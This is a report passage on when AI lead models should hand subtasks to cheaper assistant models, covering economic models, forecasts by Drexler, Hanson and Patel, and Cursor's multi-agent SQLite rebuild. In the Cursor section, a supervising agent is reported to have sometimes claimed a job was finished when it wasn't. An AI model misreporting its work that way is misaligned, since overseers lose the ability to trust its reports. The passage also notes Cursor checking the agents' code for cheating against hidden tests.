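In the models so far, the expert knows everything the assistant knows. A more recent paper, *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), drops that assumption. Each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and the AI is better than humans at one kind and worse at the other. The paper sets *h* to one, which removes the usual time saving, and finds that a hierarchy can still be worthwhile. The model is about humans and AI, but the paper notes that it could also describe two types of AI.

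If a weak assistant can solve 30 of 100 problems and a stronger lead can solve 65, including those 30, then the lead can solve only 35 of the 70 problems the assistant sends it. The lead's success rate falls from 65% to 50% because the assistant has already solved the easier problems.

If instead the lead could have solved only 10 of the assistant's 30 problems, it can solve 55 of the 70 passed up to it, and its success rate rises to 79%. The pair solves 85 problems, compared with 65 for the lead alone, because the assistant has handled 20 that the lead would have spent time on without solving. Ide and Talamàs call this effect *screening*. The pair may also solve some of the 15 problems that neither could solve alone if the lead can build on the assistant's partial solutions, an effect they call *knowledge integration*.

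Their main result is that a better assistant can make the lead's time more valuable. If the assistant learns to solve five of the 15 problems that neither it nor the lead could solve, the lead receives 65 problems and solves 55, or 85%. If the assistant instead learns to solve five that the lead was already solving, the lead solves 50 of 65, or 77%, and its time is worth a little less than before.

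Of all the models here, this one gives the best theoretical support to the claim that weaker assistants can improve the work. It also explains why copies of the lead couldn't do the same, since they have the same gaps. But it requires the assistant to know something the lead doesn't, and Ide and Talamàs think that differences in ability are probably less uneven between AI models than between AI and people. A small model trained to imitate a large one is especially unlikely to have strengths of its own. Models with different training are better candidates, such as one that specialises in reading scans or in a particular programming language.

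### The cost of coordination

Specialising makes people more productive, but Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that the size of the market limits how far they can specialise. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit.

In their model, a team of *n* workers divides up the tasks needed to make one product. Output per worker before coordination costs, *B*(*n*), rises with team size because each worker can spend more time learning and practising a narrower set of tasks. The coordination cost per worker, *C*(*n*), also rises, because larger teams have more shirking, disputes over who gets what, and misunderstandings. The best team size is the one at which an additional worker raises *B* and *C* by the same amount.

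For example, if *B* is 10√*n* and *C* is *n*, the best team has 25 workers. If coordination costs twice as much, the best team has about six. A modest change in the cost of explaining and checking can therefore greatly change how finely a job should be divided.

Becker and Murphy give examples of work that people don't divide. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. Specialists exist for diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer. Historians could each become expert on just a few years, but they would constantly have to consult colleagues about the years before and after. Similarly, in software, when a change in one file depends on choices made in another, two workers who can't see each other's contexts may produce parts that don't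 fit.

Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical and become different through specialisation. Copies of an AI model also start a job identical, but they don't need to specialise, because the developer has already paid for the training and every copy has all of the resulting skills. If a larger team brings no extra gains from specialisation but raises coordination costs, the best team in their model has one member. Splitting a job among copies can still finish it sooner and keep each copy's context short, but neither advantage comes from specialisation.

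Their model also predicts that specialisation increases as knowledge grows. At most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, by their estimate, compared with more than 75% of US physicians by the time they wrote. This trend may not extend to AI, because it reflects how little one person can learn in a lifetime. A large model can learn both medicine and law in the same training run, so a developer's main reason to build a specialist is that a smaller model may be cheaper to run.

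### A rule for handing down a subtask

None of these papers covers the decision that an AI lead faces many times in a single job: whether to hand down one particular subtask. The following rule, which is this report's own, adds the risk of failure to the earlier calculation for an office. Let *L* be what it costs the lead to do the subtask itself, *W* the cost of the worker, *B* the cost of writing the brief, *C* the cost of checking the result, and *p* the chance that the lead has to redo the work. Delegating is cheaper if

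*W* + *B* + *C* + *pL* < *L*.

The failure rate at which delegating stops paying is therefore

*p* = 1 − (*W* + *B* + *C*) / *L*.

The table applies the rule to a large subtask and a small one, with invented but plausible costs. In both cases the worker costs a tenth as much as the lead.

| | Large subtask | Small subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Lead does it alone | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Worker | $0.10 | $0.02 |
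| Brief | $0.05 | $0.04 |
| Checking | $0.15 | $0.08 |
| Total if the lead redoes one in five | $0.50 | $0.18 |
| Break-even failure rate | 70% | 30% |

Delegating halves the cost of the large subtask but saves only two cents on the small one, because the brief and the check don't shrink in proportion to the work. The worker on the large subtask can fail more often than it succeeds and still save money, because a failed attempt wastes only 30 cents while a successful one saves 70.

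In Arya and Jain's tests on command-line tasks, GPT-6 Luna cost a third as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol. Even if writing briefs and checking work cost nothing, trying Luna first and giving its failures to Sol would save money only if Luna failed less than two-thirds of the time. Luna failed 91% of the time, so this approach would have cost about a quarter more than using Sol from the start. These were whole tasks, however, and a lead can instead hand down just the parts that a small model is likely to get right. A later section reports how much this saves in practice.

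A worker that is a copy of the lead costs nearly as much as the lead unless it can work from a much shorter context, so the rule allows little overhead. A copy may still be worthwhile if the company values speed, which the rule doesn't include.

The rule also assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose the check on the large subtask catches 90% of them. The worker fails 20% of the time, so 2% of all results are wrong and go unnoticed. The lead makes mistakes too, and suppose that 0.5% of its own results contain an error that nobody notices. If such an error costs *E*, delegating is cheaper when

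0.48 + 0.02*E* < 1.00 + 0.005*E*,

leaving aside the small chance that the lead makes a mistake when it redoes the work. The two sides are equal when *E* is about $35. A wrong entry in an internal list of suppliers may cost less than that to put right, so the lead should delegate. A wrong dose in a patient's record could cost vastly more, and the lead should do that work itself, even though delegating would halve the direct cost.

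Better checking can change this. If the company spends 30 cents on checking instead of 15 and catches 99% of failures, only 0.2% of results contain unnoticed errors, and delegating is cheaper whatever an error costs. The lead could check its own work just as thoroughly, but that would also raise its cost. Delegation therefore works best on subtasks whose results are hard to produce and easy to check, such as code that must pass tests.

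### Lowering the effort instead

If the lead can do the subtask at a lower effort setting, with no brief or hand-off, *L* in the rule should be the lower cost of doing it that way.

Suppose the large subtask costs the lead $1.00, with 40 cents spent on reading and 60 cents on thinking and writing. If low effort cuts the 60 cents to 15 without making the result worse, the lead can do the subtask for 55 cents. Delegating, with any redoing also at low effort, costs 41 cents, so it now saves 14 cents instead of 50, and the break-even failure rate drops from 70% to 45%. Low effort competes best with an assistant on subtasks that are mostly thinking. If reading makes up only 10 cents of the original dollar and low effort again cuts the rest by three-quarters, the lead can do the subtask for about 33 cents, while delegating costs about 37, so the lead should keep the work.

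There is little public evidence from 2026 on whether the result is as good at low effort. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to using an earlier version of Fable 5.2 for office work, reports that in the company's own tests the model at lower effort "often matched or exceeded" earlier models at their highest effort. The guide recommends lower effort for long runs of easy steps and for work that the model can easily check. Much of the work a lead might give an assistant fits that description.

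The guide gives no scores or costs, so it doesn't show how much money lower effort saves. It also compares Fable 5 with older models rather than with the kind of small current model that a lead would use as a worker. Anthropic doesn't treat low effort as a complete substitute for a cheaper model. When the guide came out, Cowork defaulted to the less expensive Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic considered the right choice for everyday tasks. The company advised users to keep Fable 5 for their most important work.

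## Forecasts: many narrow services, or copies of one capable mind

The rule for handing down a subtask assumes that both a strong model and a weak one are available. Forecasts of very capable AI differ on whether both will be. Some describe a large collection of limited systems with no general expert among them, while in others, companies use copies of their best system for every job.

### General ability from bounded services

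*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that general ability does not require a general agent. Drexler describes AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a document or planning a route. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. If the existing services cannot handle a request, a development service builds one that can, which is slow and expensive the first time. Drexler calls the whole collection *comprehensive AI services* and considers it a form of general intelligence.

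A narrow service can still be highly capable. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but only translate. It would count as an assistant in diplomacy because it couldn't do a diplomat's whole job, but it might translate better than any diplomat, and it might not be cheap.

Drexler's main reason is that knowledge comes in clusters. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel. A company that runs a chemical plant needs all three, but coordinating the specialists requires little of what each one knows. A single system that did everything would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could see them. Developers can test separate systems one at a time and have some check the others.

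Drexler also cites a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, called experts, from a pool of thousands. The experts started with the same structure and specialised during training without being assigned subjects. But this example could equally support the opposite conclusion. The experts and the managing component are parts of one model that learned as a whole, so they can share work without written briefs or checks on reports. If a large model can divide labour internally this easily, it has less need of separate assistants.

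Drexler shares three of the four premises in the argument from human staff: most work breaks down into bounded tasks, matching tasks to services takes little effort, and a narrower system can do each task well. The fourth premise, that the expert is scarce, doesn't apply in his account because no system has to be capable of the whole job.

A general model that beat specialized systems at their own tasks for the same money would count against this forecast, and this has largely happened. In 2019, Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, identifying faces and translating English into French. He also expected diminishing returns from extending a single system to all human knowledge. Companies now use the same language model to translate, write software and review contracts.

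In a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler accepts that language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated, but thinks the abstract picture still fits "quite well". It does fit how companies use the models. A harness may call a general model thousands of times, each time for a bounded task, and the model retains nothing afterwards. The services he described exist, but many of them are the same model with different instructions.

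### How far complex work comes apart

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and described the issue as "task lumpiness". Work is lumpy if it comes in large pieces that one mind has to handle whole.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, thinks a lot of difficult work is like this. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he uses writing those comments as an example. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, which kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

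Ngo accepts that a capable system may have parts, but objects to parts whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand. Developers were already getting better results by training one network on a whole task than by assembling hand-designed components, and Ngo expected the same at larger scales.

Ngo also points out that people mostly use the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If every service has to read, reason and plan, it is more efficient to build one system that does these things and can pick up new tasks quickly. This is a good argument about training costs, but a weaker one about running costs.

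The most relevant disagreement is about how capable a system must be to coordinate the services. Ngo thinks that combining them to handle unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. Such a coordinator would be close to a human-level AI, and the services under it would be its assistants. Drexler expects coordination to need much less knowledge. Developers could test this by giving the same services a stronger and then a weaker coordinator. If the results hardly changed, that would support Drexler's view.

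Ngo does agree that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything better than humans. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

### Agents and tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act on their own will outcompete systems that only give advice. Branwen is arguing against Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal that advanced AI work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets a person decide whether to take it.

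Part of the argument is that humans can slow a system down. If a human takes up half the time needed for each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Humans can also make a system's decisions worse, as happened in chess. When people and computers first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, computers had improved so much that teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes.

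The human was the weaker partner in those teams. A weak AI assistant might likewise improve the work of today's lead system but make a stronger one's work worse.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which outside software to use. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

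That argument covers what the two systems can do but not what they cost. An agent that can do everything a translation program does may cost much more per page. Gwern also lists the use of outside software among agents' advantages, so an agent could outcompete tools and still use them for its own work.

This argument weakens Drexler's view less than it first seems to, because some of the services he describes are themselves agents. He expects AI to take over decisions that have to be fast, while people keep the strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. Gwern expects competition to push people out of more and more decisions. They disagree mostly about human control, and a capable AI could use assistants in either case.

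### Copies that last for an afternoon

An economy could also have many expert minds but no cheap ones. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would happen if the first human-level AI were a brain emulation, or *em*. To make one, engineers scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. The em thinks like the original person and can do the same job. Hanson assumes brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make only a few small changes. They could not, for example, reduce an em to the part that handles invoices.

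They can copy it, though, with all its memories and habits. An employer can train one em and make a million copies. Competition between copies pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. A mediocre clerk takes as much hardware as a brilliant one, so nobody has a reason to run the mediocre one.

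Short-lived copies called *spurs* do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day. The spur does its task, often in about an hour of its own time, and then ends or retires. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Some of the saving presumably comes from not paying for rest, since an em that works 12 hours a day also needs hardware for the other 12. But whatever the spur could have learned from the task is lost.

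A spur needs hardly any explanation because it remembers everything the original knew when the two separated. A harness can do something similar with a language model by starting a worker with the lead's entire context. But if that context is 100,000 tokens long and the worker takes 30 steps, rereading it adds about 30 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol, even at the discounted price for reused text. The lead could write a 500-word brief for less than a cent. Starting the worker with a good brief and a nearly empty context is therefore cheaper, unless the task depends on a lot of background.

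Ems also run at different speeds. The typical em is about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Managers and programmers run especially fast, which lets a manager coordinate more workers. Hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em at a tenth of the speed costs a tenth as much per hour but takes ten times as long, making it no cheaper per job. A low effort setting, by contrast, reduces the thinking done on each job.

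Hanson leaves the simplest work to ordinary software. Programmers' time would be so cheap that they would spend more of it making this software run efficiently. He expects other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, so they would be tools, not assistants. His forecast includes nothing between these tools and a full human mind. Even in the ems' virtual worlds, background characters that behave intelligently would usually cost too much to include.

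A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) asked whether anyone would put an em (an emulated brain) of the world's best taxi driver in a self-driving car, since ems are not the cheapest way to do such jobs. The reader was right about driving, because driverless taxis now carry passengers without emulated brains.

Hanson's scenario rejects the first and last of the four premises. In it, expert time costs little more than the hardware, and no cheaper mind exists to take over the routine work. Language models count against the scenario because they provide a cheaper mind. Their prices differ by a factor of 80, and they reached their present abilities before anyone had emulated a human brain. The scenario is still useful for describing what happens when engineers can copy a mind but can't make a smaller one.

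### Junior work when companies can copy their best people

With language models, developers can do both. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, considers the consequences in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Google could run as many copies of an AI version of him as it had chips for. Patel imagines these copies replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, reviewing every change to the company's code and answering every customer's message. Copies of Elon Musk could both design a car's batteries and repair the car at the dealership. The copies would all have the same aims, and Patel expects almost no misunderstandings between them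 because they could exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other.

A company like this would have no junior staff in the usual sense, because it wouldn't need to train successors to its experts. But copies of its best worker wouldn't necessarily do the junior work. According to Patel, an extra copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies", and filling any role would cost as much as the computing it uses. In routine work, these small costs add up over many tasks. Suppose a customer's message and account history come to 3,000 tokens and the reply to 300. At current list prices, answering would cost 3.6 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and about 0.05 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. Ten million messages a day would cost $131 million a year with Fable and $1.6 million with Haiku.

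The company should take that saving only if Haiku's answers are almost as good as Fable's. If a bad answer costs the company $50 in lost business, the saving disappears once Haiku gives one more bad answer than Fable in every 1,400 messages. If both prices then fall by 90%, Haiku is still 80 times cheaper, but one extra bad answer in 14,000 messages is enough to cancel the saving. Falling prices therefore favour using copies of the best model for everything, unless the small model's answers improve as well.

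However, computing power may remain scarce, and Patel expects some roles to get more of it than others. The chief executive's decisions might justify spending $100 billion a year on computing. For other jobs, the company would make specialised copies by *distillation*, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Patel thinks these copies would still know most general facts, because facts take up little room in a model. The company would save money by leaving out complex skills that the job doesn't need.

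A distilled copy that can run a data centre but not negotiate a merger is an assistant in the sense used here, even if its training began with a copy of the chief executive. Patel's company therefore has assistants, although it trains them itself and never moves them into broader roles.

Patel treats computing, rather than expert time, as the scarce resource. He assumes that roles differ in how much ability they need and that splitting up the work adds almost no overhead. He relies on cheaper workers only for the jobs that go to distilled copies. If frontier models became much cheaper and companies still sent most routine work to small ones, that would be evidence against the prediction that the best worker will be copied into every role. Frequent misunderstandings between copies would count against his claim about communication. Patel suggests in a footnote that copies might do better to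 keep using something like text, because summarising an idea forces the sender to work out what matters.

### Narrow calls and small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) makes the most direct case for assistants. It argues that most of the calls an agent makes to a language model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date, summarising a standard document or putting a request into the format a program requires. Developers often use a large general model for these calls and then write long instructions to restrict it to a small part of what it can do.

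The authors work at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, although they say the views are their own. Some of their evidence comes from Nvidia's small models, and they cite its software as a way to run such models efficiently. Nvidia also earns a great deal from chips for large models, so it is hard to say which side of the argument favours its commercial interests.

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model for a particular task in a few hours on one chip, for instance so that it always answers in the required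 format. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

The paper also describes how to move work from a large model to small ones. Developers record the agent's calls, remove private data and group similar calls together. Once they have 10,000 to 100,000 examples, they train a small model on each kind of task and let it take over from the large model. They repeat the process as the work changes. A large model can still direct the work and handle whatever needs general reasoning.

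The paper answers three objections. The most common is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. The paper argues that developers can make up the difference on a narrow task by retraining the small model or letting it reason for longer. It adds that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that broader understanding hardly helps.

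That last reply holds only if somebody has already divided the problem well, and the paper doesn't count the work of doing so. Errors in simple subtasks can also do harm. If a job takes 50 calls in a row and any mistake ruins it, a model that is right on 99% of calls finishes about 61% of jobs, while one that is right on 99.9% finishes about 95%.

The second objection, which Belcak and colleagues accept as valid, is that large models benefit from economies of scale. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from many customers, while a company's own specialist model may sit idle. If a small model costs a twentieth as much at full load but is busy only 5% of the time, it has no cost advantage over a large model that is always busy. The company also needs staff to run its specialist model. Belcak and colleagues hope that better scheduling and cheaper infrastructure will help, but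 consider the question open. The objection is much weaker against small general models such as Haiku and Luna, because their providers also combine demand from many customers.

The third objection is that large models have a head start, which the industry may keep building on. The paper accepts that this could happen, and attributes the head start to past investment in large data centres, benchmarks that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. It doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that developers tried small models and found that correcting their mistakes cost more than the models saved.

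Belcak and colleagues accept all four premises, except that expensive computing takes the place of scarce expert time. Records of the calls real agents make could show that they are wrong, because even if most calls are narrow, a few difficult ones may account for most of the cost, so replacing the narrow ones would save little. GPT-6 Luna's low scores on command-line tasks are weaker evidence against them, because the scores measure performance on whole tasks and the paper's claim is about individual calls.

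The case for retrained specialists is strongest for work that a company repeats many thousands of times, such as processing invoices. A company that wants one memo on forty suppliers' warranties will never collect 10,000 examples for retraining. It would have to use a small general model without retraining it, or give the whole job to the strong model.

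## Frontier planners with cheaper workers: Cursor's rebuild of SQLite

A company can also divide one large job, leaving the decisions to a frontier model and the rest to a cheaper one. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, tested this in July 2026 by having several combinations of models write their own version of SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs. Wilson Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) that every combination eventually passed the same tests. The job cost $1,339 when a frontier model planned and a cheap model wrote the code, compared with $10,565 when a single frontier model did both.

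Cursor had a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the harness and makes Composer 2.5, the cheap model. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was buying Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was also in the comparison. The purchase went through in August, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product is now called Grok Build.

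### The task and the hidden tests

The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual and had to implement all of it in the programming language Rust. They had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet. Cursor graded their work on sqllogictest, a test suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries whose correct answers are known. The grade is the share of queries the new database gets right. Cursor didn't tell the agents that the suite existed, and its staff read the code after each run to look for cheating.

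A database can pass this suite and still be far from usable. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that the suite checks only whether answers are correct, not how fast the database is or how it behaves when several programs use it at once. SQLite's developers run it alongside three other main sets of tests, and they also simulate crashes, power failures and disk errors. They consider it relatively easy to write an engine that handles valid input on a working computer, which is what Cursor's agents were graded on, and harder to write one that copes when something goes wrong.

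SQLite's source code is also public, so the models may well have seen it in training. That could especially help a cheap worker, which could fill gaps in its brief from memory.

SQLite's manual saved the planners a lot of work. Loose instructions had caused trouble in an earlier project, in which Cursor's agents spent a week building a web browser. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents told to implement the specifications went deep into obscure, rarely used features and paid too little attention to speed until the instructions mentioned it. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that most software teams have no comparable manual because they are still deciding what to build. Their planners would have to revise briefs more often and their workers would produce more unneeded code, so cheap workers might save less.

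### Why planners don't write code

Cursor calls its group of agents a swarm and arranges it as a tree. A planner at the top splits the goal into parts, then gives small parts to workers and large ones to other planners, which split them again. Only workers write code, and they do no planning. In the browser project, each worker had its own copy of the code and didn't communicate with other workers. When it finished, it sent its planner a report that included any concerns and anything it had done differently from the brief.

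Cursor tried simpler arrangements first. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a version in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one of them could edit at a time. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. In a later version, one agent planned the work, supervised the workers, reviewed their code and merged it. That agent sometimes did the work itself or said the job was finished when it wasn't.

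Lin's explanation is that an agent doing a whole job needs too much in its context. It has to track the overall goal and its place in the tree while working on the details of one piece of code. Over a long job, it either loses track of the goal or does the details badly. A planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow task. Lin suspects dividing the context this way matters more than having many agents work in parallel, and short contexts also save money.

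The overloaded agent's trouble fits this explanation, which applies equally well when the workers are copies of the planner, as in the GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 swarms. Lin gives no formal grade for a single agent attempting the whole job, so we can't tell from the experiment how much dividing the job helped.

### Hundreds of agents in the same code

Dividing the work also created new problems. Cursor gave the SQLite task to both its old swarm and a redesigned one, with the same models and time limit. The difference between the two swarms was clearest with Grok 4.5.

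| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time compared | Just under two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

A *merge conflict* occurs when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. The old swarm saved about 68,000 sets of changes before Cursor paused it, saving them at around 70 times the new swarm's rate, but much of this activity was agents interfering with each other's work.

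Some of the waste came from planners that had no information about each other and separately designed the same component. The old run ended up with three packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. In the new swarm, planners have to make design decisions themselves, and they aren't allowed to delegate the same decision to two branches of the tree.

Other planners did know about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Planners now record their decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the references lead to the code that needs to change.

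Workers were bad at resolving merge conflicts and tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. Lin had written in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but the new swarm gives each conflict to a neutral agent. Cursor had once tried sending all work through a single agent for quality control and merging, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

Files that many agents edited also grew too large, because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the total size. A worker can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up.

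The opposite problem was that agents avoided changing the most basic code even when it was wrong. Cursor now lets them break it on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that hits an error can read the comment and fix its own part.

Cursor also tried a shared folder of notes called the Field Guide. Agents write down what surprised them, up to a length limit, and the harness shows the folder's index to every new agent. Lin calls the early results promising.

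These are the coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's model, and better software reduced them without changing the AI models. After four hours, the old swarm's scores ranged from 11% to 77%, while the new one's ranged from 73% to 85%. With Fable 5 planning, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one needed 9,908. When delegation fails, the cause may be the harness rather than the workers. A good harness is expensive to develop, and the months Cursor spent on this one aren't included in the cost of any run.

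### Reviewers with different blind spots

In a long job, later work builds on earlier mistakes, so Cursor added agents that review the code. It tried running them on different models and giving them different information, such as the worker's full record, only its output, or only the codebase. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more because they missed different errors.

How much this helps depends on how often the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss a fifth of all errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 20% still get through. If half of each reviewer's misses are errors that none of them can see, about 10% get through, and adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind hardly helps.

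Like the emergency-department scribes, these reviewers can help by looking at something else, and they don't have to be weaker models. Lin says review costs much less than the work it checks and suspects it improved quality a lot. However, the post doesn't include the number of errors each kind of reviewer caught or results for the swarm without reviewers.

### What each mix of models cost

Cursor formally graded four mixes of models. It also ran two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on their own to see what they would cost. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the total cost of each run, taken from Cursor's chart.

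| Planner | Worker | Cost | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Formal |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Formal |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Formal |
| Opus 4.8 alone | | $5,153 | Informal |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Formal |
| Fable 5 alone | | $20,057 | Informal |

All four formally graded mixes eventually scored 100%, so the final grades can't show whether one database was better than another. Cheaper implementers did reduce quality in an experiment described in a later section, which also discusses how that fits with Cursor's result. In the three cheapest runs, the workers used models made by Cursor or its future owner.

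In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411, leaving $928, or 69% of the total, for the planners. Lin says only that the planners used a small fraction of the tokens, but the prices allow a closer estimate. The run used 2.6 billion tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer's lowest rate, for reused text, as $0.20 per million tokens. If Cursor calculated its costs at list prices, the $411 paid for at most about 2.1 billion worker tokens, so the planners used at least a fifth of the total. They used at most 31%, because workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run.

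If the planners used a quarter of the tokens, their tokens cost an average of $1.43 per million and the workers' cost $0.21. The planners accounted for most of the bill because each of their tokens cost almost seven times as much. Cheaper workers could have saved at most $411, even if they were free, while planners that did the same work at half the price would have saved $464.

**GPT-5.5's extra tokens.** The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, almost 23 times as much as the Composer workers. The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to price, but its token counts suggest that the GPT-5.5 workers also used far more tokens. The whole run used 14.7 billion. If the workers' share of the tokens matched their share of the cost, they used about 13 billion, almost seven times the Composer workers' roughly 2 billion, at a little over three times the average price. At that price, 2 billion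 tokens would have cost about $1,400.

Lin doesn't explain the extra tokens. The harness may have suited GPT-5.5 less well. Cursor wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it because it kept going into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The extra tokens may also be due to chance, since Lin reports only one run of each mix on the new swarm.

Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it cost slightly less as the planner because it used less than half as many tokens. But its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers and cost at least $1,300.

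Perhaps Fable's plans left more for the workers to figure out. If so, spending less on the lead's briefs can add more to the workers' cost than it saves. But Fable may also have chosen a more elaborate design, since its database had 9,908 lines of engine code and Opus's had 4,645. The Fable mix started faster, though, passing about two-thirds of the tests within an hour.

The most direct evidence that cheap workers save money comes from comparing each Anthropic model alone with the same model directing Composer. Using Composer as the worker cut the cost by 74% with Opus and by 89% with Fable. Lin also describes the run with a swarm of GPT-5.5 copies as GPT-5.5 "alone", so the Anthropic runs were probably swarms of copies too, which would make them the right comparison.

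Savings like these would matter on bigger jobs. According to The Decoder, 64 instances of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, another software project, into Rust. They wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000.

The comparison's weakness is that Cursor graded the two solo runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. The solo runs may also have produced more software. Cursor published the code from the Opus solo run, and *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* puts it at about 200,000 lines of Rust with 5,650 tests. That count probably includes much more than "engine code", so it isn't comparable with the 4,645 lines from the Opus mix. But if Opus alone built a more complete database, some of the extra $3,800 paid for that. Even the published version lacks the file locks that separate programs need to share a database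 safely.

Grok 4.5 did both jobs for $1,928, less than Fable and Composer together. A company could therefore get most of the saving from one moderately priced model, without dividing the work between a strong model and a weak one. The Opus mix was still about 30% cheaper than Grok, but token use varied so much between runs that a second attempt might reverse the order.

### Whether Composer was an assistant at all

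Composer 2.5 is much better at programming than the small models discussed so far. According to Cursor's *Composer*, it scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 69.4% for Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on a test of fixing bugs in several programming languages. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens, five times as much as GPT-6 Luna, which failed most of Arya and Jain's command-line tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a worker as weak as Luna would do.

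Composer might have built the database without a frontier planner. In that case it wouldn't count as assistant-level AI for this job, and most of the $928 spent on planning would have been unnecessary. Cursor didn't test Composer in both roles, although Lin would like to try every pairing of planner and worker in future. There is some reason to expect that Composer would have struggled, because being good at writing code may not be enough to plan a large project. During the browser project, Lin found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding.

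## Giving the legwork to a small model: Delegent and partial routing

Composer 2.5 may have been good enough to build Cursor's database without a planner. Two studies from November 2026 avoid this doubt because they also tested the workers alone. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) gave 30 programming tasks to two small models. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and runs on one workstation chip, solved five. MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop, solved none. But when either model worked as an assistant to GPT-6.1 Sol, the cost of using Sol for tasks of this kind fell by two-thirds, and Sol solved as many as before.

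### How Delegent divides the work

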